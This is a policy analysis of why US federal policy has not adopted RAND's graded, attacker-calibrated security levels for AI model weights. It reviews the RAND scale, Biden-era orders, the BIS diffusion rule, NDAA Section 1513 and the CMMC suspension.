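# Why US federal policy has not adopted graded, attacker-calibrated security levels for AI model weights

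## Security levels for model weights and the proposed explanations

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. In a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its day, they take up terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model if they know its basic architecture and can pay for the computers. They can then use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

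*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, proposes five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to a stronger kind of thief than the one below it. No US federal rule requires frontier developers in general to meet any level on this scale or a similar one, and there are six main explanations for this.

The case for protecting weights starts with a difference in cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief skips the large bill and pays only the small one. Theft of the architecture is harder to prevent, because an engineer can carry it out of the building in memory. The weights are bulky, and most people who use a model never need to read them. Leaks have happened all the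 same: RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time got out for good. (Models that a developer releases openly fall outside the scale, since there is nothing left to steal.)

Companies have commercial reasons to protect their model weights. The argument for legal requirements is that a stolen model could harm people outside the company, so a security budget that makes sense for shareholders may be too small to protect everyone else.

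### How the scale works

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then assigned a security level, SL1 to SL5, to each class. The figures below come from the definitions reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extended the scale from weights to research know-how.

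| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
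| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. These budgets probably understate what a state can do, because an intelligence agency pays for its tools and access once and then uses them in many operations. OC3 combines outside criminals, who have skill but no access, with employees, who have access and perhaps little skill. RAND grouped them because a defender has to spend about the same to stop either. RAND describes a system at SL4 as "likely" able to thwart most of the attackers it is meant to stop, but says only that someone could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5.

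A definition of this kind doesn't tell a developer how to meet it, so each level also has a benchmark, which lists the minimum controls that a typical system at that level would have. To draw up the lists, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and catalogued 38 ways someone might get at the weights. The experts rated how feasible each route was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then placed the control against each route in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. For instance, if a route scored 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4, the control against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes followed roughly that pattern, out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, partly so that the failure of one control would not expose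 the weights.

The benchmarks are structured expert judgment, and RAND wrote that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes the lists as "preliminary benchmark security systems" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still called the levels they built on the same foundation "preliminary".

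RAND graded levels of protection but did not specify which models need which level. A statute based on the scale would need a second scale for how dangerous or valuable a model is, and a rule to connect the two. RAND called the assessment of large-scale danger from models "a nascent field".

### From SL2 to SL3, and what SL5 adds

A developer that meets SL2 keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops, encrypts them, logs every sensitive interaction and hires an accredited outside firm to test its defenses. Its whole relevant development team can still access the weights, and researchers may keep extra copies on other internal servers as long as each copy has the same protection. SL2 does not address disloyal employees, although RAND considered insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

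To reach SL3 the developer would have to gather the weights into a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else, and take away researchers' freedom to make another copy. It would also have to stop authorized staff from reading the weights directly. They would work through a restricted interface instead, for which RAND offers several designs:

- a small set of functions that the security team has vetted
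- a secure server that runs any code but lets very little data out, for example less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year
- an isolated network in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave

The benchmark also allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the output-limited server, 50 to work with the weights on the isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

Much of the remaining change concerns staff. Every employee would have a background check, and people with access to the weights would face extensive screening every six months. Two people would have to approve any change to sensitive code. The security team would need at least two dozen members or 5 percent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger, so a developer with 4,000 employees would need 200. A skilled outside team would attack the system with real employee credentials to find out what an insider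 could do. The changes would also affect research because, according to RAND, popular software for debugging and interpretability work (the study of what happens inside a model) relies on full access to the weights and doesn't fit any of the suggested interfaces.

These changes are large, but a big technology company could make them without becoming a different kind of organization. Under SL5, it would be more like a secret government facility. SL5 includes everything in SL4, such as physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data and a security team of about 100. The developer would also have to keep the weights on a completely isolated network or inside purpose-built tamperproof hardware, supervise everyone who entered, and provide personal protection for key staff. It could use only hardware and software that it made or got from extremely reliable suppliers. Protection would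 have to match what the government requires for its most restricted secrets, with eight independent layers of defense, compared with two at SL3.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that developers would need help from the national security agencies. That judgment is now somewhat out of date. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, facilities for running models under very high security can now be built with proven technology, though with limited connectivity and fixed software. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

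### Other ways to write a security duty

Requiring developers to keep "reasonable" security is easier for a legislature than setting graded levels. Such a duty fits any company and does not go out of date, which explains much of its appeal. But what counts as reasonable depends on which attackers the company expects. A developer that plans for criminals will build a very different system from one that plans for a foreign intelligence service, and both can call the result reasonable. RAND had a similar worry about flexible security frameworks, in which each organization sets its own requirements. It warned that without some shared calibration, organizations can end up with "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security takes.

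FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, has graded security levels, but they are based on the harm a breach would cause, not the attacker's capability. Auditors check the controls required at each level, but don't have to assess whether a particular foreign intelligence service could defeat them. The SL4 benchmark calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the program's top level, among many other requirements, so a cloud service could hold the highest FedRAMP grade and still fall well short of SL4.

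The Pentagon's three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is only partly calibrated to attackers. *CMMC for AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a unified assessment model for contractors that handle certain categories of regulated data, and the level required depends mainly on how sensitive the data is. The top level is also meant to counter skilled and persistent groups that often work for states. RAND nevertheless placed it at SL3, as a useful set of measures against persistent attackers who are not states.

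Security levels calibrated to attackers are hard to audit. An auditor can establish whether a company encrypts its disks but cannot establish whether a building would hold out against a thousand specialists with a billion dollars, and RAND conceded that judging which real systems meet a level is "challenging and even controversial". A workable law would probably have to rely on a list of controls. The attacker class would still be useful for explaining the length of the list and deciding when the government should lengthen it.

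### What exactly is missing

As of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation requires frontier developers in general to protect their weights to a graded standard, whether or not the grades refer to attackers. Congress has imposed one narrower mandate. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, requires the Pentagon to write a risk-based security framework for the AI it acquires and to bind its contractors to it.

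In the June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the President told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order provides for cybersecurity and insider-risk terms around that access, but it sets no security levels for how developers store their own weights, and it expressly withholds any authority for mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the framework addresses weight security, but because it is voluntary, it would not require developers to meet any security level.

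Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully. It told Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By July the department was lifting those controls, Nextgov reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The episode shows that the government can act quickly and forcefully against a frontier developer. But the license requirement applied to only one company and governed who could receive the models. It did not specify how capable an attacker Anthropic's defenses had to stop.

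On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

### Six explanations and what each predicts

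The explanations are compatible, and several may be partly true. But they predict different things, so they can be tested.

The simplest explanation is that officials saw no need for rules because companies had already made voluntary commitments to protect their weights. RAND observed in 2024 that developers' own safety policies often set levels by the type of attacker but had no concrete plans for the security measures. The Accord continues this voluntary approach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". If this explanation is right, officials would cite companies' promises when they decline to regulate, and pressure for binding levels would grow when a company weakens or breaks a promise.

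If deregulation explains the lack of security levels, there should have been a proposed rule, or at least an instruction to some agency to write one, before President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). If there was neither, the change of president may explain why nobody started afterwards, but it cannot explain the lack of earlier work. The export controls on Anthropic also fit this explanation poorly, because an administration that objected to every burden on AI developers would probably not have imposed them.

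Another possible explanation is that no agency has both the legal power and the staff to set security levels for private companies. If so, levels should appear where the government is the buyer, because it can write security terms into a contract without a new regulator. Congress's Pentagon provision fits this well, but it doesn't strongly support the explanation, since defense work is also where the security argument is strongest and where contractors can hope to pass the cost on to the customer. Stronger evidence would be proposals that failed specifically for lack of legal authority, or an agency that received the authority and promptly used it.

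If industry resistance explains why security levels were not adopted, there should be records of it, such as comment letters, lobbying disclosures, and drafts that lost their security provisions after companies complained. The complaints would have to be about security levels specifically, because a company that opposes AI regulation in general has not necessarily objected to them. Resistance should also be strongest among the companies furthest below the proposed level. A company already operating near SL3 would lose little from a rule set at SL3, and might even welcome one that forced its competitors to catch up.

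The fear of classification-like burdens concerns clearances, isolated facilities, and limits on foreign staff and on publication, all of which belong to the top of the scale. Objections should therefore cluster at SL4 and SL5 and be mostly absent at the lower levels. RAND's interviews give this some early support, since the most controversial measures for SL4 and SL5 were those expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. If burden is the obstacle, existing graded schemes such as CMMC should also face opposition, because companies already bear their costs. If CMMC turns out to be growing while security levels for AI make no progress, burden alone would not explain the difference.

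Finally, officials may have doubted that the levels were ready for law or worth their cost. If so, their doubts should match those of the experts, who agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were divided about SL4 and SL5. Doubt about readiness therefore reasonably explains why there is no rule for the highest levels, but it does not explain well why there is no rule at all. Officials with only technical reservations could have required SL2 as a minimum and left the higher levels for later. They may have thought such a minimum pointless, since many of the experts RAND consulted believed that organizations already had many of the lower-level controls in place. But better benchmarks would not change that view, because it concerns whether a rule is worth having.

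## Legal texts: federal orders and rules from 2023 to January 2025

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration issued five texts that bear on the protection of model weights: two executive orders, a proposed reporting rule, a national security memorandum and an export rule. None of them set graded security levels, although the export rule came fairly close, with detailed conditions for storing weights. RAND published its scale at the end of May 2024, so officials had almost eight months to use it before the administration left office. That they had not done so is evidence against deregulation as the reason for the missing levels.

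### Reporting on security

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, seven months before RAND's report. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. These developers had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, who owned and held the weights and how they protected the weights physically and against cyberattack. They also had to report safety test results and explain how they protected the training process "against sophisticated threats".

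That phrase is the only mention of an attacker in these reporting duties, and it concerns the training process, not the weights, which a separate clause covers. A bigger limitation is that developers had to report how they protected their weights but didn't have to protect them, so a company with no protection could have complied by reporting that.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, tested the reporting with a pilot survey in 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring a company to notify BIS each quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer BIS's questions. Owners of very large computing clusters would have the same duty. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.

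The proposal's language on weights repeated the executive order's almost word for word. RAND's scale had been public for more than three months by then, and BIS could have asked each company which level it met, or which class of attacker it planned for. This would have been a small burden on the companies and would have shown the government how far they were from SL3. BIS took comments until October 11 and had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the order the rule was meant to carry out. Because a proposed rule is not binding, no general reporting duty remained.

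### The 2024 memorandum and the federal sites

The national security memorandum on AI, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024, is much clearer about who the attacker is. The memorandum made it federal policy to protect the AI industry's intellectual property from foreign intelligence services, and to help companies do so where necessary. It emphasized technical artifacts that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful AI system, a description that fits model weights well. Biden told the intelligence agencies to check whether their priorities covered threats to American AI, and gave them 180 days to identify weak points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors might exploit.

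The memorandum assigned all of these tasks to government agencies, and the 180 days ran out in April 2025, after Trump took office. His revocation order of January 20 did not list the memorandum, but it told the National Security Advisor to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The outcome of that review matters little for weight security, because the memorandum gave developers no security duty, graded or otherwise.

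Executive Order 14141, of January 14, 2025, imposed duties on companies, but only on those that wanted to use federal land. It told the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites where private developers could build data centers for frontier AI at their own expense. Developers who won a site would have to meet security requirements there and help evaluate their models' implications for national security. The order didn't sort the security requirements into levels. Trump revoked it in July 2025 in a new order on data center permits.

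### What the diffusion rule controlled

BIS released the most ambitious of the five texts, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a week before Biden left office. The diffusion rule, as it is usually called, is mostly about the export of advanced chips, but it also added the weights of certain AI models to the list of controlled goods and technologies, as entry 4E091.

The entry covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. A company needed a license to send such weights to any foreign country. BIS would normally refuse a license if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls.

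BIS used computation as a rough proxy for a model's capability, and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. First, controlling smaller models would achieve little, because their weights were already stored all over the world and similar models were available from foreign sources. Second, government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it much easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

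Open models were exempt. BIS knew of none above the threshold, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and concluded that for now the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. It cited benefits to small research groups that study model safety and small companies that build translation tools. A developer could also train an open model further without making it subject to the control, as long as the extra training used no more than 25 percent of the original computation or 2×10^25 operations, whichever was higher.

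The exemption also meant that a closed model escaped the control if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best open model, because a thief would have no reason to steal it when he could download one as good. A strong open release would therefore have raised the threshold for every developer. RAND had left open which models need which protection. BIS gave a partial and very simple answer, that only models above this moving threshold needed protection.

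The control did nothing for weights stored in the United States. A developer could keep its weights in Virginia, sell access to foreign customers over the internet and never need a license. BIS even avoided burdening developers' foreign staff. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if it happens in California, but BIS exempted regular employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries. (Commerce's 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, by contrast, did cover the company's own foreign employees.)

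This is hard to reconcile with BIS's argument for the control, which applies equally to weights stolen from a building in Virginia. BIS wrote that even one case of diversion could be extremely dangerous, that a terrorist group with the weights might permanently have the model's full abilities, and that thieves could copy stolen weights and instantly send them anywhere.

### The storage conditions and RAND's levels

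The rule's security conditions applied to two groups. The first was developers who wanted to store covered weights abroad without applying for a license each time. They could do so if the recipient was based in the United States or a partner country and the facility met certain conditions, but never in China or any other country under a US arms embargo. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the conditions applied to weights stored in a partner country such as Britain. The license exception seems to require them there, but BIS elsewhere refers to protecting models in places with a heightened risk of diversion. The second group was "validated end users", data center operators that BIS would approve in advance to receive large numbers of chips. They had to meet a longer list of conditions, including rules on ownership and suppliers.

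The conditions are in a supplement to the export regulations. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the supplement in full in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The table compares the conditions with the closest items in RAND's benchmarks.

| Subject | Diffusion rule | RAND's benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| General controls | FedRAMP High plus nine further controls, with yearly attestation by an accredited outside assessor | Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High are one item in the SL4 list |
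| Storage | Devices that no other organization uses | SL3: a few centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else |
| Data leaving the system | A monitored limit on every interface; if the weights could leave within six months, only a narrow, vetted interface | SL3: vetted functions, or a server that releases, for example, under 1 percent of the weights per year, or an isolated network |
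| Number of people with access | No fixed limit | SL3: at most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access |
| Staff | A vetting plan, exclusion of people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed state, and an insider-threat program | SL3: background checks on everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights |
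| Building | No windows in the server core; round-the-clock patrols, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response | SL5: supervision of everyone who enters |
| Suppliers (validated end users only) | No advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in arms-embargoed states | SL5: only self-made hardware and software, or extremely reliable suppliers |
| Attackers | The operator's own analysis of an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunity | Each level defined by the attackers it should stop |

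The conditions don't match any one of RAND's levels. For the data center as a whole, BIS borrowed from demanding existing standards, and took part of the building requirements from the Pentagon's construction criteria for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. But the rule is much looser than RAND's levels on the measures specific to model weights, which separate SL3 from SL2. For instance, operators didn't have to limit the number of people with access to the weights, and they could run other work on the same machines as long as it was their own.

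The BIS supplement and RAND's SL3 differ most clearly in their limits on data leaving the system. Under the supplement, an interface could give fairly free access to the weights if it was too slow to release all of them within six months, which for two terabytes of weights means about 11 gigabytes a day. RAND's example limit of 1 percent per year would allow about 55 megabytes a day, or 1/200 as much. BIS also told operators to set each limit no higher than the interface needed for its legitimate function, so many limits would have been much lower than the six-month maximum. A facility could still have met every condition in the supplement and fallen short of SL3.

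The conditions also did not vary with the strength of the attacker. AGORA's copy shows a single baseline for every covered model. BIS told operators to treat the weights as information of the highest sensitivity on a federal scale that, like FedRAMP's levels, is based on harm. The supplement required operators to be free of ownership or influence from Macau or the arms-embargoed states, and to keep certain people with past ties to those states out of their data centers. These rules identify whom to keep out, but an operator who knows that the thief may be Chinese still doesn't know whether to prepare for an ordinary intelligence operation (OC4) or a top-priority one (OC5).

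The instruction to analyze the threat comes closest to attacker calibration. Operators had to assess what an adversary could do, where their own defenses were weak, how likely an attack was and how much harm it would do. But BIS didn't specify which adversary to assume or how good the defenses had to be, which leaves the same gap as a duty of "reasonable" security.

BIS used tiers elsewhere in the rule. It sorted countries into three groups. For the middle group, it let small chip orders through with little paperwork, capped the number of chips each country could import under ordinary licenses, and gave approved operators a larger allowance that rose every quarter through 2026. So a general dislike of tiers probably does not explain why BIS set a single security baseline. BIS may have thought that all models above the threshold deserved about the same protection, or it may have found one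 list easier to write. Its explanation of the rule does not mention RAND's levels.

### How the rule ended

The diffusion rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15. BIS's guidance page for companies, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, lists a deadline of January 2026, a year after the rule's publication, for meeting the conditions for storing weights.

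No company had to meet that deadline. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Commerce Department issued a press release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department called the policy ill-conceived and told its enforcement staff to ignore it, but it did not change the regulations. According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that some companies had been told they could still use the license exceptions the rule had created. Another speaker doubted that anyone could safely rely on a website notice that contradicted the regulations in the Federal Register.

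Removing the rule took another year and a half. BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 that would have rescinded parts of the diffusion rule, then withdrew it on March 13 without publicly explaining why, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) noted. In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the matter at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

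A general control on the export of frontier model weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The department could have announced that it would start enforcing that control, including its storage conditions, against all developers, but it chose to deal with one company instead.

On November 19, 2026, BIS formally ended the general control on weights, which had been in the regulations for 22 months. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, rescinded the regulations that had implemented the diffusion rule and stated that BIS had never enforced them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 is gone, while a few provisions about chips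 remain. Without the entry, the old storage conditions no longer apply to any models.

### Deregulation as a partial explanation

Over fifteen months, the Biden administration first asked developers how they protected their weights, then set conditions for weights stored abroad and for data centers on federal land. It did not propose security levels for weights held by private companies in the United States, or tell any agency to start work on them. Trump's deregulation cannot be the whole explanation, because there were no domestic levels to remove.

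Eight months is a short time in federal rulemaking. BIS took more than ten months after Executive Order 14110 just to propose quarterly reports, and a security standard would surely have been harder to write. So the lack of a finished rule by January 2025 is very little evidence that officials did not want one, and even the lack of a proposal is only weak evidence.

The lack of any instruction to draft security levels is more telling, because an instruction takes only a paragraph. Biden signed two suitable documents after RAND published its scale, the October 2024 memorandum and the January 2025 order on data center sites, and both set agencies many tasks and deadlines. Either could have told the Commerce Department to draft levels for frontier developers. The department was evidently capable of drafting them, since its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote conditions for weight storage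 that outside assessors could check as part of the diffusion rule, which BIS described as the product of about a year's work with other agencies.

Deregulation still mattered, because the Trump administration dropped the reporting duty, the security terms for federal sites and the storage conditions, which were the most likely starting point for a domestic standard. A Democratic successor might have extended the storage conditions to domestic data centers and added levels to them. Nothing in the five texts indicates that anyone had planned this, but the trend across them makes it plausible.

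In each case where the administration imposed actual security requirements, the government already controlled something the company needed, either permission to export or federal land. That pattern fits the explanation that no agency had clear power over security inside a private American data center. BIS's explanation for not restricting open models suggests another possible reason. The agency said that the most advanced closed models were, in its assessment, "closely held by their developers". Officials who believed that would have seen the main danger in weights going abroad, and may have been content to leave domestic security to the companies.

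## A test case: the security framework ordered for Pentagon AI contractors

The US Congress has ordered graded security for model weights in only one law, Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The section uses the government's position as a customer and binds only the Pentagon's AI contractors. The act became law on December 18, 2025, eleven months after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI, so it helps test the deregulation explanation. What the Pentagon has done since then helps test the explanations based on burden and cost.

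The Senate Armed Services Committee included an early version of the framework in a bill it approved in July 2025. The same bill also ordered a report on how small businesses were coping with CMMC, the Pentagon's existing three-level cybersecurity scheme, as Friedman noted in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* (2025).

### What contractors would have to protect

Congress explicitly listed model weights, along with source code, training data, the methods used to develop a system and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. This list is broader than RAND's 2024 scale, which covered only weights. It seems to include both the developer's own copy of the weights and any copy on Pentagon servers, because Congress covered "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". That matters because a thief would target the least protected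 copy.

The duty applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, including a cloud provider that only hosts a model. But it covers only AI that the Pentagon acquires. If a developer sold the Pentagon one model and kept a stronger one for internal use, the framework would not cover the stronger model.

Developers can also stop being contractors. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, offers models from companies such as Google and xAI. But in February 2026 the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic over contract terms, so even a leading developer may not remain a supplier.

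The framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned training data, counterfeit parts and insider threats. For insider threats, Congress mentioned only the Pentagon's own workforce, whereas much of SL3 consists of measures against insiders at the developer. Congress did not require rules for contractors' staff, but the Pentagon could still write them because Congress asked it to cover all relevant aspects of security.

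### How the law grades security

Congress told the Pentagon to make security proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of a system "being stolen or tampered with". This grades systems by harm, as FedRAMP does, and supplies a principle that RAND left out for deciding which models need more protection. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need more security than one that sorts supply requests.

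The Pentagon must also use threat reports and assessments of risk to work out which of the most capable AI systems attackers may want most, and give those systems priority. In a paragraph headed "Security levels", Congress ordered requirements for contractors that would reduce the risk from those attackers. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal term for the federal computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information.

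| | Section 1513 | RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Pentagon contractors, for AI the Pentagon acquires | Any developer of closed models |
| Assets | Weights, code, data, methods and evaluation software | Weights |
| Number of levels | Left to the Pentagon | Five |
| Basis for the levels | Harm from theft or tampering, and attackers' interest in the system | The attacker's skill and resources |
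| Strongest attacker | Not specified | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion |
| Top level | Similar to national security systems | Matches protection of the government's most restricted secrets |
| Cost of slowing AI | The Pentagon must weigh it | Not part of the definitions |

The word "levels" appears only in that paragraph's heading. The text implies at least two sets of requirements, since one must be the most stringent, but the Pentagon could comply with two levels or ten.

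Section 1513 is also vague about the attackers. Congress headed one paragraph "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but the text below applies "highly capable" to the AI systems and describes the attackers only as those who want them. A gang that hopes to sell a stolen model and an intelligence service that hopes to use one would both qualify, although RAND puts them in different classes. Still, Section 1513 improves on the diffusion rule, which would have had each data center operator analyze the threat for itself. It assigns the assessment to the Pentagon, which can draw on intelligence reports that companies never see.

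Congress did specify an attacker elsewhere in the act. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Neither section requires the Pentagon to base its strictest requirements on that guidance, but if it did, they could come fairly close to SL4 or SL5.

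Despite the comparison with national security systems, the Pentagon could write a top tier well below SL5 and still comply. National security systems include the computers inside weapons as well as networks for top secret information, and their protection varies a good deal.

Congress also asked that any additional requirements suit all Pentagon software as far as feasible, with optional components for highly capable AI. This could weaken protection for weights. For example, RAND's limit on how much data may leave a server each year works because weights are so large, but it makes little sense for ordinary software. The Pentagon would have to add such a measure through the optional AI components.

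### The cost clause and the missing deadline

To bind contractors, the Pentagon has to amend its procurement regulations or do something similar. It must weigh the drawbacks, including the one Congress named, slower development and deployment of AI, against the benefits of reducing national security risks and the Pentagon's own risks from using commercial software. Requirements also have to be narrowly tailored to the technology and to the contractor's task, so a company that only stores a model may face different terms from the one that trained it.

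The duty to weigh costs applies to the contract rules, not the framework, so the Pentagon could in principle describe a demanding top tier and impose little of it on contractors. That would be hard to reconcile with Congress's order that the framework impose requirements on them.

How the Pentagon will balance speed against security is uncertain. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect it to favor speed. They cite a January 9 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The same strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with whatever slows AI down. Kraus, however, regards cybersecurity as one of the few safety questions on which the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, since Hegseth has included secure use in the department's definition of responsible AI.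 Both readings are plausible, because an official who wants to keep Chinese hackers out of military AI may still dislike a rule that delays a purchase by six months.

Congress did not set a deadline for the framework or for the contract rules. It asked the Pentagon for an implementation plan with timelines and milestones, but that plan is part of the framework, so it has no due date either. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the Pentagon was due to update the congressional defense committees on its progress.

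Crowell & Moring compares this with CMMC, which began with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in the autumn of 2025. If the AI framework took as long, contractors would not have to follow it until about the end of 2031. The firm nevertheless expects the framework to matter well beyond defense, because the Pentagon buys so much that its terms may become the industry's de facto standard. If it is finished, the contracting rule could therefore partly substitute for a general one.

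### CMMC and its suspension

Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, by extending its existing security schemes, and named CMMC as one of them. The practical case for this is that CMMC already had levels, assessors and contract clauses, which the Pentagon had spent years getting through rulemaking.

But CMMC is not a very good fit for model weights. It covers regulated government information that contractors hold, whereas a developer's weights are normally its own property. Most of its requirements come from guidance by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171, which covers the protection of sensitive but unclassified information. A contractor could meet Level 2 without taking any of the measures that RAND designed for weights, such as restricted interfaces.

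The scheme has three levels, with two ways of checking Level 2. Their status changed in July 2026, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains.

| CMMC requirement | Who checks | Since July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The contractor itself | In force |
| Level 2, self-assessed | The contractor itself | In force |
| Level 2, certified | An accredited private assessor | Suspended |
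| Level 3 | Pentagon assessors | Suspended |

Phase II of the scheme was due to start on November 10, 2026. It would have required contractors to get accreditation from an outside assessor to win contracts at Level 2, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). On July 13 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and all later steps, and told contracting staff to remove the suspended requirements from solicitations and contracts that already had them.

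The pause affects weight security more than the attention to small firms would suggest. Congress had wanted the AI framework to extend CMMC's security levels, but the Pentagon has suspended the highest one, Level 3. RAND placed Level 3 at SL3, and it was the only part of CMMC aimed at persistent, often state-backed attackers. For now, program managers may ask contractors only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2.

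The Department of War's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defense work, as well as a severe shortage of assessors. The decision was part of a broader effort to speed up military purchasing and reduce bureaucracy. The Pentagon kept the underlying duty to protect defense information and said it would enforce the NIST standard through self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

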